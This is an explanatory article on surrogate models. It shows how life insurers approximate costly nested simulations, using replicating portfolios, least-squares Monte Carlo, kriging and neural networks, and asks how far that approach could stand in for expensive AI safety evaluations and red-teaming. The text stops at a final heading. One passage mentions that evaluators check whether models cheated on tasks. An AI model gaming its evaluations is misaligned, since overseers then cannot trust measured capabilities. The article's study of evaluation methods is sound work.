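# Surrogate models for costly AI safety evaluations: how far they can be trusted in rare and extreme cases

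## What is a surrogate model, and why would a safety evaluation need one?

A surrogate model approximates the results of another model that takes much more time or computing power to run. Actuaries, who rely heavily on surrogates, call them proxy models. People usually build one by running the original model a limited number of times and fitting a simpler model to the results. They then use the simpler model to estimate the results they haven't computed. Developers and evaluators of AI systems also have reason to want surrogates, because the tests that bear most directly on safety are slow and costly. Many of these tests concern rare or extreme events, which take the most testing to observe.

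Life insurers have faced a version of this problem for years. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires a company to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. To calculate that amount, the company has to value its balance sheet in many possible versions of the next year, with different interest rates, share prices, death rates and policy cancellation rates. Even one valuation takes a lot of computation. Life policies carry guarantees that may pay out decades later, so the company simulates thousands of further futures from that one starting point and averages over them. Actuaries call this nested simulation.

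Hursey, Cocke and colleagues (2014) give typical sizes in *Heavy Models, Light Models and Proxy Models*, a working paper for the British actuarial profession. A company might manage 50 full valuations but want 10,000 or 100,000. If each valuation took, say, 1,000 simulations, 100,000 scenarios would take 100 million simulations, while the 50 the company can run would take 50,000. Those 50 are too few to give the answer directly, because if the company drew them at random, there would be only about a 22% chance that even one was as bad as the one-in-200 event. So the company fits a surrogate to the 50 valuations and runs the 100,000 scenarios through it.

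The surrogate is often a polynomial in the risk factors, and sometimes a replicating portfolio, a set of bonds, shares and options whose cash flows match those of the liabilities. Hursey and colleagues acknowledge that it is a model of another model. The only reason to trust its valuation of the company is that it agrees with the full model in those 50 scenarios, so in every other scenario the company is relying on the fit.

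### The vocabulary, with small numbers

Suppose an insurer is worried only about a fall in share prices and can run its full model only twice. The model gives a loss of €10 million for a 10% fall and €20 million for a 20% fall. These two scenarios and their results are the *fitting set*. A straight line through them is the *surrogate*, and it predicts a loss of €15 million for a 15% fall. Using a surrogate outside the range of its fitting set is *extrapolation*. For a 40% fall, for example, the line predicts a loss of €40 million. But if the insurer has promised its customers a minimum payout that takes effect once shares fall by 30%, the full model might give €70 million, and the two runs would not have revealed the extra loss.

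Suppose a surrogate estimates the losses in 1,000 equally likely scenarios, and we sort them by size. A *quantile* is the loss at a given position in that list. The 50% quantile is the median; the 99.5% quantile is the loss that 995 of the 1,000 scenarios do not exceed. Say the five worst losses are €90, €100, €110, €140 and €210 million, and the sixth worst is €85 million. The one-in-200 *value at risk* is then €85 million, because only five losses in 1,000 are larger. The *expected shortfall* at the same level is the average of those five, €130 million.

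Value at risk marks where the *tail*, the rare and extreme end of the distribution, begins, but it does not measure how bad losses get beyond that point. If the worst loss were €710 million instead of €210 million, the value at risk would stay at €85 million while the expected shortfall would rise to €230 million.

### What AI evaluations cost in money and time

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each step requires at least one more call to the model, so tasks with more steps tend to cost more. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one task from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, costs $1.19. A question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, costs about $0.006.

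*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 prices for running three frontier models on five agent benchmarks. One pass through a whole benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935. That is affordable once, but a team that repeated the test after each of thirty changes to its agent would spend about $21,000 to $28,000 on that benchmark alone.

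Broad comparisons cost more. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight agent benchmarks. These sums mostly cover one attempt per task, which is weak evidence of reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running the HAL comparison eight times would cost about $320,000. A single run of one agent on PaperBench, which requires replicating 20 research papers from scratch, costs around $9,500.

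All these prices are rough, reliable only to about an order of magnitude. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) documents one run with a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76. The difference came from how cached prompts were counted.

Time may be the tighter limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Optimal stopping* (2026) that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while faster release cycles leave less time to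 run them. Evaluators can save computation by capping how much an agent may use, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* presents evidence that such caps lead them to underestimate what agents can do, which in a safety test is worse than overestimating it.

Public information about expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, is mostly about time. In one form that OpenAI describes, experts try the model on real tasks from their own field, and their judgement feeds into its assessment. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that red-teaming of GPT-4o in 2024 began about two and a half months before launch, though for many models that had outside testing before release, no duration is public. By July 2026, some testers had told Axios that they were getting days where they used to get weeks (*The people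 testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The same article gives one of the few public prices. An evaluation company wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, and found that a single such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model had run.

Human trials cost the most. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a biology laboratory. The 153 novices had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without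 it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. A personal account of the trial on METR's website (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, plus more than a year's work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

That account's author, who helped set up the trial, does not think money is the main obstacle. Leading biology benchmarks cost similar amounts to build, most of a trial's costs are fixed, and skilled staff are scarcer than funds. The author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to validate the cheaper benchmark tests that developers run on every model in between. Actuaries work in a similar way, using a few heavy runs to support a lighter method. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, expects problems if evaluators continue as they are, because tight budgets substantially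 delayed the detection of new capabilities in simulations based on METR's data.

### Matching the two fields

| | Life insurer | AI developer or evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One possible state of markets and policyholders next year | One query or task put to a model; or one AI model |
| Expensive run | A full valuation with thousands of simulations | An agent evaluation, a red-teaming exercise, a human trial |
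| Surrogate | A polynomial or a replicating portfolio | A formula that predicts the expensive result from cheap tests |
| Quantity wanted | The loss that only one year in 200 exceeds | The failure rate across all uses; the score of a new model on a dangerous task |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Too little capital in a crisis, or capital lying idle | Release of a dangerous model, or delay of a harmless one |

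No published work seems to apply replicating portfolios, or insurers' experience with them, to AI evaluations. The table is therefore an untested analogy, not a description of what evaluators already do.

There is some mathematical substance to it all the same. Hursey and colleagues write most insurance surrogates in one form. For each scenario *s* in the fitting set, they look for weights β such that

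β₁X₁(*s*) + … + β_K X_K(*s*) ≈ *y*(*s*),

where the X's are simple functions of the risk factors and *y* is the full model's valuation. Song and colleagues predict how well an AI model will do on an agent benchmark with a formula of the same shape. There *s* becomes an AI model, the X's become its scores on cheap test questions, and *y* becomes its score on the expensive benchmark. Both are linear regressions.

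The insurance and AI cases are less alike in how much data they have. Hursey and colleagues call for at least as many expensive runs as there are weights to find. Song and colleagues have 14 AI models and, in their main example, 100 questions. Ordinary regression cannot determine 100 weights from 14 results, so they select the questions in a separate step and constrain the weights. An insurer can also improve its fit by running another valuation in any scenario it chooses, but an evaluator cannot get another frontier model on demand.

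The insurer's full model and the biology trial also differ in how noisy their results are. The insurer's model gives nearly the same answer each time if it runs enough simulations. The $1.9 million biology trial produced nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI ran from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A surrogate built to predict the trial's result would therefore have a very imprecise target.

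### Three different tails

In the table, "scenario" can mean two things on the AI side, which causes a good deal of confusion. People who speak of "tail risk" from AI may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

*Rare failures among very many uses of one model.* Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation per million. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching this, but 100 million conversations will contain around 100 cases. After *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a rate above one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. At HAL's average price, that is about $550,000. Flaws in the test also start to matter. METR reports the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time,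 but not 99%, partly because a 99% figure would need many more tasks and would be far more sensitive to broken ones. Of the three tails, this one is most like the insurer's, because the expensive test could in principle reach every part of the distribution if the evaluator had the budget.

*A new model more capable than any in the fitting set* requires the surrogate to extrapolate, like the straight line at a 40% fall in shares. The population here consists of AI models, and testing the older ones more thoroughly makes the fit steadier but doesn't bring the new one into range. "Tail" is a slightly odd word for this case because it isn't rare. Developers build frontier models to surpass earlier ones, so nearly every important release is more capable than the models used to fit the surrogate.

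The expensive evaluation can also become unreliable at the same point. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. That November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills were becoming more difficult to measure.

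A surrogate cannot be fitted to rare, severe harm in the world, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a virus made in a laboratory, because no evaluator can run that as an experiment. The biology trial measured whether novices could finish laboratory tasks, which is only one step towards such an epidemic. It did not measure who would attempt one, what materials they would have, or who might stop them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

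That step from five to two is a judgement, and even a surrogate that reproduced the trial perfectly would not make it any less uncertain. Insurers face a similar gap between their full model and a real financial crisis, which no proxy can close however well it fits the model.

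## How do replicating portfolios and other insurance surrogates work?

Insurance surrogates all replace some part of a nested simulation. *On the Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement Based on Nested Simulations* (Bauer, Reuss and Singer, 2012) describes the full calculation for a life insurer under Solvency II. It estimates how much available capital, the market value of assets minus that of liabilities, the insurer might have in one year.

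1. It values its assets and liabilities as they are today.
2. It simulates many versions of the coming year. These are the *outer scenarios*. They follow real-world probabilities, because the question is how often a bad year happens.
3. From the end of each outer scenario it simulates many possible continuations, the *inner scenarios*, which run for the 30 or 40 years until the last policy ends. In each one, the model works out what the company would pay its customers every year.
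4. It discounts those payments to the end of the first year and averages them over the inner scenarios. The average is the estimated value of the liabilities in that outer scenario. Subtracting it from the assets gives the available capital.
5. It computes the loss over the year in every outer scenario, sorts the losses and reads off the 99.5% quantile.

The inner scenarios follow different probabilities from the outer ones. Nobody trades 30-year life policies on an exchange, so they have no market price. The company therefore values them using *risk-neutral* probabilities, which it adjusts until the average discounted payout of any traded bond, share or option equals its market price.

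For outer scenario *i*, with N inner scenarios numbered *j*, the estimated value of the liabilities is

V̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₜ CFₜ(*i*, *j*),

where CFₜ(*i*, *j*) is the discounted payment in year *t*, and *t* runs from the second year to the last. With M outer scenarios, the model has to run M × N times. Fernandez-Arjona (2019), in *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance*, did this at full size once, to have a reliable answer against which to compare cheaper methods. The test case was a simulated group of 1,000 customers whose investment funds carried a guarantee for 40 years. It took 100,000 outer scenarios with 10,000 inner scenarios each, or a billion runs. If one run took a second, a single processor would need almost 32 years.

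Many processors can share the scenarios between them, but the years within a single run must be computed in order, because each year's payments depend on what happened in earlier years, for instance through the reserve from which the company shares profits with its customers (Andrès, Boumezoued and colleagues, 2026, *Approximation of stochastic insurer balance-sheet results using signatures of economic scenarios*).

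### Splitting a fixed budget

A company with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between outer and inner scenarios. With few outer scenarios, the 99.5% quantile depends on a handful of bad years and changes a lot from one simulation to the next. With few inner scenarios, each valuation is noisy, and this noise does not cancel out in the tail, where some scenarios look terrible only because their few inner runs happened to go badly. The noise doesn't change the average loss, but it spreads the losses out, so more of them exceed any high threshold.

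Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, put this into a formula. If α is the true probability of a loss above some threshold, the mean squared error of the simulated probability is roughly

α(1 − α)/M + θ²/N².

The first term is variance and falls as the company adds outer scenarios. The second is squared bias and falls with more inner scenarios; θ depends on how noisy the inner runs are and on the shape of the loss distribution near the threshold. For a large budget, the best number of inner scenarios, N, grows with the cube root of the budget, and the best number of outer scenarios, M, grows with the budget to the power 2/3. A company with eight times the budget should therefore double its inner scenarios and quadruple its outer ones. Its typical error would halve, whereas in a simulation with no inner step, eight times the runs would cut the error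 by a factor of 2.8.

Their example is a portfolio of 100 positions whose true losses follow a normal distribution with variance 1.09. Using N inner runs per scenario adds noise that raises the variance by 1/N. The true one-in-200 loss is 2.69. With one inner run per scenario, the simulation would give 3.72, which is 38% too high. It would give 2.77 with 16 runs and 2.71 with 64.

Gordy and Juneja wrote mainly about portfolios of derivatives, and they used results like these to question whether firms need shortcuts at all. In a very large portfolio, even one inner run per position can be enough, because the pricing errors of many separately simulated positions cancel out. Life insurers probably benefit less because their policies often share an investment fund and profit-sharing rules. The model therefore has to run the policies together, and their errors tend to go in the same direction.

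The budget can also be very small. Fernandez-Arjona allowed each method 10,000 runs. The best split for nested simulation was 100 outer scenarios with 100 inner scenarios each, so the worst 1% of the outer scenarios was a single scenario.

Accounts differ on how much insurers use plain nested simulation. Fernandez-Arjona says it is usually infeasible and notes that most large life insurers use surrogates. Wolf writes in *On the Estimation of Own Funds for Life Insurers* (2026) that firms typically run it only for mandatory regulatory reports and use approximations for more frequent checks in between.

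### Choosing the basis functions

Most surrogates have the form that Hursey and colleagues use, a weighted sum of simple functions of the risk factors, called *basis functions*. Least squares sets the weights to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the surrogate's results and the full model's over the fitting set. Somebody has to choose the basis functions, and outside the range of the fitting set the prediction depends mostly on that choice.

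Suppose an insurer guarantees that a customer's fund will be worth at least €100, so the guarantee pays max(100 − S, 0) when the fund is worth S. The fitting set has five points, S = 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, where the guarantee pays 20, 10, 0, 0 and 0. With only cash and the fund itself as basis functions, the surrogate is a straight line, and least squares gives 6 − 0.5(S − 100). As a portfolio, this is €56 in cash minus half a unit of the fund. The line is within €6 of the correct payout at every fitted point, but at S = 40 it predicts €36 when the guarantee pays €60.

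Two obvious ways to improve the fit are to add higher powers of S and to add a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell the fund at a fixed price, called the *strike*. A put with a strike of 100 pays exactly what the guarantee pays.

| Basis functions | Largest error at the five fitted points | Prediction at S = 40 (true value 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and the fund | 6 | 36 |
| Cash, the fund and S² | 1.7 | 109 |
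| Cash and all powers of S up to S⁴ | 0 | −840 |
| Cash, the fund and a put struck at 90 | 4 | 72 |
| Cash, the fund and a put struck at 100 | 0 | 60 |

Adding S² makes the fit much closer but roughly doubles the error in the prediction at 40. The fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five points and predicts that the guarantee pays minus €840. It fits the data exactly as well as the put struck at 100 does, so we can't use any statistic computed from those five results to choose between them. We prefer the put because we know the terms of the contract. Someone who knew there was a guarantee but thought it started at 90 would be off by 12, a smaller error than that of any of the polynomials.

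So extrapolation is only as good as the choice of basis functions. The example is simpler than real cases because one instrument matches the liability perfectly. A real insurer's liabilities have many such kinks, some caused by management's rules for sharing profits or by customers' decisions to cancel, and it is not obvious which instrument, if any, has the same shape.

### Replicating portfolios

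A replicating portfolio is a surrogate whose basis functions are all financial instruments. *Replicating Portfolio Approach to Capital Calculation* (Filipović, 2016) lists candidates including bonds, inflation-linked bonds, share and property indices, share options and swaptions, which are options on interest-rate swaps. The insurer runs its full model in a limited number of scenarios and records what it would pay its customers each year. It also works out what each candidate instrument would pay in the same scenarios. A regression then finds the quantity of each instrument that makes the portfolio's cash flows match the customer payments as closely as possible. Filipović reports that, in practice, companies use 1,000 to 5,000 scenarios and end up with 10 to 50 instruments.

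The company uses these instruments because they are easy to price, and it doesn't have to buy any of them. A formula gives the value of each bond and option from the interest rates and share prices at the end of an outer scenario. The company multiplies each value by the quantity of that instrument in the portfolio and adds up the results to estimate the value of its liabilities. It can do this for 100,000 outer scenarios without any inner simulation.

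"As close together as possible" can mean several things. Natolski and Werner (2017), in *Mathematical Analysis of Replication by Cash Flow Matching*, compare the criteria that insurers use. Write Lₜ for the discounted liability payment in year *t* and Fₖₜ for the discounted payment from one unit of instrument *k*. *Cash-flow matching*, in its commonest form, chooses the quantities wₖ to minimise

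Σₜ E[(Lₜ − Σₖ wₖFₖₜ)²],

where E is an average over scenarios, so it penalises a mismatch in any year. *Terminal-value matching* adds up the years first and minimises

E[(Σₜ Lₜ − Σₖ wₖ Σₜ Fₖₜ)²].

If the liability pays €10 million in year 5 and the portfolio pays the same discounted amount in year 6, cash-flow matching counts two errors of €10 million and terminal-value matching counts none. The capital requirement depends on the value of the payments, not their timing, which favours terminal-value matching. Filipović notes that the German Actuarial Society recommended it in 2015. Natolski and Werner agree that it gives a tighter mathematical bound on the error in the capital figure, but they also cite extensive tests in which it did worse on new scenarios. They suspect overfitting, because the criterion in effect lets the portfolio move money between years, which is a lot of freedom when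 there are few scenarios to fit.

Choosing the instruments is harder than fitting them. Fernandez-Arjona points out that swaptions alone come in thousands of combinations of maturity, length and strike. Including them all in the regression risks fitting noise, but an analyst who leaves out the right kind of instrument has no systematic way to find it. Instruments have no natural order like the degrees of a polynomial, so an analyst who has tried swaptions must choose among hundreds of exotic derivatives, and someone must program the cash flows and prices of each before testing it.

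No such list of instruments can capture every feature of the liabilities. Bonds and options do not respond to death rates or cancellations, so, as Natolski and Werner note, insurers usually confine replicating portfolios to market risk. The standard version also holds the same quantities throughout, and Andrès and colleagues object that it can match the liabilities only if they behave like a fixed basket of instruments whose payoffs don't depend on the path of prices. Liabilities generally don't behave this way. Suppose a guarantee locks in the fund's highest value so far. The insurer owes much more if the fund rose to 150 and fell back to 100 than if it stayed at 100, but an ordinary option that expires at the end pays the same in both cases.

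Filipović shows that the capital estimate converges to the true one if the company keeps adding instruments, or trading strategies that react to the path, until they can reproduce any payout. For an imperfect surrogate, one of his inequalities shows that the error in the expected shortfall of the worst 1% of years is at most 100 times the surrogate's average absolute error over all years. The factor is 100 because the whole error might occur in the worst 1%. An average error of €1 million could therefore mean an error of €100 million in the figure the company needs.

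### Least-squares Monte Carlo

Insurers also widely use another approximation, *least-squares Monte Carlo*, according to Pelsser and Schweizer in *The Difference between LSMC and Replicating Portfolio in Insurance Liability Modeling*. Longstaff and Schwartz popularized it in 2001 for pricing American options, which the holder may exercise early. Its basis functions are usually polynomials in the risk factors. They can include risk factors that a replicating portfolio cannot handle, such as death and cancellation rates.

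The method also divides the runs differently. The company in Hursey and colleagues' example, which used 50,000 runs on 50 scenarios, could instead value 25,000 scenarios with two inner runs each. Two runs give a very inaccurate valuation of any one scenario, but some valuations will be too high and others too low, so a regression through all 25,000 averages out most of the noise. The company then reads its quantile off the fitted curve instead of the noisy points, which avoids most of the upward bias that Gordy and Juneja describe. The fitting set also includes more extreme scenarios. If the company drew its scenarios at random, about 125 of the 25,000 would be at least as bad as the one-in-200 event.

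The curve must still have the right shape. A polynomial of degree three in ten risk factors has 286 terms, so the analyst has to leave most of them out or find a lot of data. Gordy and Juneja accept the method when there are not too many risk factors and the relationship is not too nonlinear, but they warn that its bias can be hard to assess, whereas the bias of nested simulation has a known form.

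Building these surrogates still requires judgement. *Deep Least Squares Monte Carlo methods for the valuation of variable annuities* (2026) compares polynomials with neural networks on policies whose holders choose when to withdraw money. The polynomials did slightly better, but finding suitable basis functions for them took much more preliminary work.

### Regress-now and regress-later

Replicating portfolios and least-squares Monte Carlo also differ in the date of the information they fit to. A *regress-now* method fits the value of the liabilities directly to what the company will know at the end of the first year, such as the share price on that day. A *regress-later* method fits the payments to what will be known when they fall due, then values the fitted formula as of the end of the first year. Glasserman and Yu introduced these terms in 2002. Insurers usually apply least-squares Monte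 Carlo as regress-now. The doctoral thesis *Portfolio replication and least squares Monte Carlo with application to insurance risk* (2016) shows that replicating portfolios amount to the regress-later form of least-squares Monte Carlo.

The earlier guarantee shows why the date matters. Suppose the fund stands at 100 at the end of the first year and then moves to either 80 or 120, with equal risk-neutral probabilities and no interest. The guarantee will pay 20 or 0, so at the end of the first year it is worth 10.

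Regress-now relates the payout to the fund's value at the end of the first year. Runs that start from 100 return either 20 or 0, so the regression has to average many of them to estimate the expected payout of 10. The typical error is 1 after 100 such runs and 0.1 after 10,000. Better basis functions would not reduce this error, because it comes from events after the first year.

Regress-later relates the payout to the fund's final value, which determines the payout without any noise. The payout is always 20 if the fund ends at 80, and always 0 if it ends at 120. If the basis functions include a put, a few runs are enough to recover the payout rule exactly, and pricing the put at the end of the first year gives 10.

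Beutner, Pelsser and Schweizer (2013), in *Fast Convergence of Regress-Later Estimates in Least Squares Monte Carlo*, prove a general version of this for single-period problems. The mean squared error of a regress-now estimate falls at best in inverse proportion to the number of runs. The error of a regress-later estimate can fall faster, because its only residual is the part of the payout that the basis functions fail to capture, which shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds more basis functions.

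Regress-later can also need fewer variables. Beutner and colleagues give the example of an option that pays the amount by which the sum of two share prices exceeds 10. The payoff depends only on the sum when the option falls due, but the option's value a year earlier depends on the individual prices. It is worth 6.25 at that point if the shares are at 12 and 6, and 7 if they are at 6 and 12.

In return, the analyst must be able to calculate what each basis function is worth at the end of the first year. This is easy for bonds and ordinary options, which have price formulas. Without a formula, the analyst must run another simulation, and Fernandez-Arjona warns that this can cancel out some or all of the computation saved. Regress-later also doesn't help if the basis functions have the wrong shape. Fernandez-Arjona's replicating portfolio did badly in the tail, probably because its instruments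 were too simple for the guarantee.

### Kriging, neural networks and path signatures

*Kriging*, or Gaussian process regression, predicts the value of each new scenario from the fitted ones, usually giving the nearest the most weight. It relies on the assumption that similar scenarios have similar values, and needs no fixed list of basis functions. It also gives a margin of error, which widens with distance from the fitting set and can help the user choose where to run the full model next. Ordinary kriging passes exactly through the fitted points, which makes little sense when they are noisy. Stochastic kriging, an extension described in *Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Kriging-Assisted Simulation with Random Covariates* (2022), allows for noise. Liu and Staum applied it to nested simulation of expected shortfall in 2010, and *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail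 Risk Measurement* (2017) addresses the same kind of problem.

Far from every fitted scenario, kriging predicts roughly the average or trend the user assumed. For the guarantee at S = 40, a user who assumed a constant average and only short-range similarity would get a prediction close to 6, the mean of the five fitted results. The margin of error would at least be wide, though its width also depends on the user's assumptions.

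A neural network with one hidden layer is also a weighted sum, but training sets the basis functions as well as the weights. In Fernandez-Arjona's network, each basis function has the form max(*a* + *bx*, 0), the shape of an option's payout. With *a* = 100 and *b* = −1, it is the put struck at 100. Training the network therefore resembles choosing both the strikes and the quantities of a set of options, without needing a list of candidates. But it takes more data than a replicating portfolio whose instruments an expert has chosen well. Fernandez-Arjona also derives a formula for the network's average value when its inputs follow a normal distribution, so the network can be used as a regress-later method.

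Cheridito, Ery and Wüthrich (2021), in *Assessing asset-liability risk with neural networks*, use regress-now instead. They train their network with importance sampling, which draws more training scenarios from the region where losses are likely to be large. This directly addresses the shortage of tail scenarios but requires knowing roughly where that region is. Their network's hidden nodes use a function that levels off for large inputs, while the function in Fernandez-Arjona's network continues in a straight line. Two such networks could agree closely throughout the fitting set and still produce very different estimates for a crash worse than any in it.

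The newest of these surrogates, from Andrès and colleagues in July 2026, deals with liabilities that depend on the whole path of the markets. A single economic scenario in their setting, with interest rates at 30 maturities and five share prices over 50 years, contains 1,750 numbers. They first compress it to a few factors, and then describe the path of those factors by its *signature*, a list of integrals along the path. For one share price Xₜ between times 0 and T, the first few terms include

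- X_T − X₀, the total change;
- ∫(Xₜ − X₀)d*t*, which measures how far and for how long the price stayed away from its starting level;
- (X_T − X₀)²/2, half the square of the total change.

A share price that crashes and fully recovers has the same total change as one that never moves, but a different integral. The surrogate is a weighted sum of such terms, and a regression finds the weights. It still needs the inner scenarios, but it saves time by replacing the insurer's slow model in each of them. Andrès and colleagues intend it for quick sensitivity checks and exploratory work, and do not propose replacing the full model with it in regulatory reports.

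*Universal approximation* theorems show that signatures and neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough terms or nodes. The same is true of polynomials, the family to which the fourth-degree polynomial belongs. In their standard form, these theorems apply only within a bounded range of inputs, and they show that good weights exist, not that a regression on a few thousand runs will find them. The choice of basis functions therefore still matters, although the theorems are sometimes taken as a reason not to worry about it.

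### An open insurer, and cheaper full runs

Researchers have found it hard to compare these methods because insurers keep their models private. Fernandez-Arjona found no open model or data set in 2019 and had to build one. In *openIRM*, Wolf, Meyer and colleagues (2025) have since published a complete internal risk model of an artificial life insurer. The model simulates interest rates and share prices, projects the cash flows of policies with a guaranteed minimum income, and calculates available capital. They calibrated it to market data from 2016 to the end of 2023, so users can run it for any trading day in that period, which includes both very low interest rates and their sharp rise in 2022. The code is public, so different groups can now test their surrogates against the same full model.

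Wolf has used openIRM and two simpler model insurers to test a way of reducing the computation that full runs need. A company can estimate its available capital from what it will pay its customers or from what will be left for its shareholders. Wolf proves that both methods give the same answer on average, although they differ in any single run. The difference between them therefore averages zero, and subtracting a suitable multiple of it from the estimate cancels part of the noise. In the best cases this cut the variance to a tenth of the usual method's, so a tenth of the inner runs would give the same precision. The gain was smaller where customers received less of the market's returns.

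*Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) covers multilevel Monte Carlo, which reduces computation in another way, by combining many rough valuations with a few precise ones. Even a tenfold reduction would leave Fernandez-Arjona's benchmark at 100 million runs, so insurers would still need surrogates with either technique. But they can use the computing time saved to fit their surrogates to more scenarios, including more extreme ones.

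## How accurate are insurance surrogates in the tail?

Insurers keep their models private, so most public evidence on the accuracy of surrogates comes from invented insurers whose full models are simple enough to run in every test scenario. Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. In one, a replicating portfolio was nearly right on average but badly wrong in both tails. In the other, a polynomial was badly wrong in some individual scenarios but gave almost exactly the right capital requirement.

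### A replicating portfolio that missed both tails

Fernandez-Arjona gave each method 10,000 runs and compared the results with the billion-run benchmark. Because each result depends partly on which random scenarios the method receives, Fernandez-Arjona repeated the comparison 100 times and averaged the absolute percentage errors. A method that was 10% too high half the time and 10% too low the other half would therefore have an average error of 10% rather than zero.

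| | Expected shortfall, losses | Value at risk, losses | Mean | Value at risk, gains | Expected shortfall, gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (millions) | −3.9 | −3.3 | −5.5 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Error of replicating portfolio | 20% | 23% | 4% | 46% | 47% |
| Error of nested simulation | 19% | 14% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Error of neural network, economic inputs | 4% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Error of neural network, random-number inputs | 15% | 11% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

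The mean is negative because the company owes the guarantee, and the tail figures are changes from that mean. Capital depends on the loss columns, so this replicating portfolio would have misstated the capital requirement by about a fifth. Its largest errors were in the other tail, where the guarantee costs the company little. In money terms, it was off by about 0.2 million at the mean and 0.8 million in the expected shortfall of losses.

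The error at the mean was a poor predictor of the error in the tail. The replicating portfolio had a smaller error at the mean than the second neural network (4% versus 5%) but a larger error in all four tail columns.

The replicating portfolio also did worse than plain nested simulation with only 100 outer scenarios, but the two methods erred in different ways. The nested results varied a lot between repetitions, which a bigger budget would have reduced. The replicating portfolio's results varied much less, so most of its error was the same each time, and more runs would not have removed it.

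The likely cause is the choice of instruments. Customers in this example pay a premium every year, which buys assets at that year's prices, and the company guarantees that they will get back at least the sum of their premiums. The amount it owes therefore depends on each year's prices. The portfolio could hold only bonds, cash, swaptions, a share index and ordinary options on that index. These instruments are poorly suited to such a liability.

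The first network took interest rates and share prices as inputs. The second took the random numbers from which the scenario generator computes those prices, so it had to learn a more complicated function. It became more accurate than the first once it had many more runs to learn from. Each network took six or seven minutes to train and run, compared with six seconds for the replicating portfolio, but insurers usually need hours or days to produce the full-model runs.

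Fernandez-Arjona tested one product with one scenario generator, and expects the conclusions to hold in many real cases but cautions against generalising to all products. The experiment was also somewhat unfair to replicating portfolios. Insurers usually try many sets of instruments and pick a portfolio by hand. To repeat the test 100 times, Fernandez-Arjona instead automated the choice with lasso regression, which drops instruments that add little to the fit. A skilled team might have found a better portfolio. The 20% error shows that a surrogate can be within 4% on average and still be useless for setting capital, but given these limitations it is not an estimate of the industry's typical error.

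### A polynomial with bad scenarios and a good quantile

Hursey and colleagues tested a polynomial with 63 terms on a savings policy that guarantees a minimum payout at maturity. Nine risks could change the cost of the guarantee, including bond yields, share prices and cancellations. They fitted the polynomial to 100 scenarios and checked it in 20,000 others. They could run their "full model" that many times because it was itself simplified, with an option-pricing formula in place of thousands of inner simulations.

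Their results show two kinds of error. *Scenario error* is the difference between the surrogate's result and the true result in one scenario. *Distribution error* is the difference between a quantile of all the surrogate's results and the same quantile of the true results. The polynomial's scenario errors ranged from −55% to +38%, but its 99.5th percentile was £441.5 million, against £442.2 million for the full model, a distribution error of less than 0.2%.

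The contrast is a little less striking than it looks, because that range depends only on the two worst results out of 20,000. In a smaller test of the same fit, with 4,500 scenarios, the average absolute error was 1.2%. The worst underestimate was about £53 million on a true cost of about £100 million. The guarantees cost £232 million in the base case, so that scenario was a good year for the insurer, far from the ones that determine its capital. The quantile was also less accurate in the smaller test, with an error of £5.0 million, slightly more than the typical (root mean square) scenario error of £4.6 million.

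### Why the errors cancel

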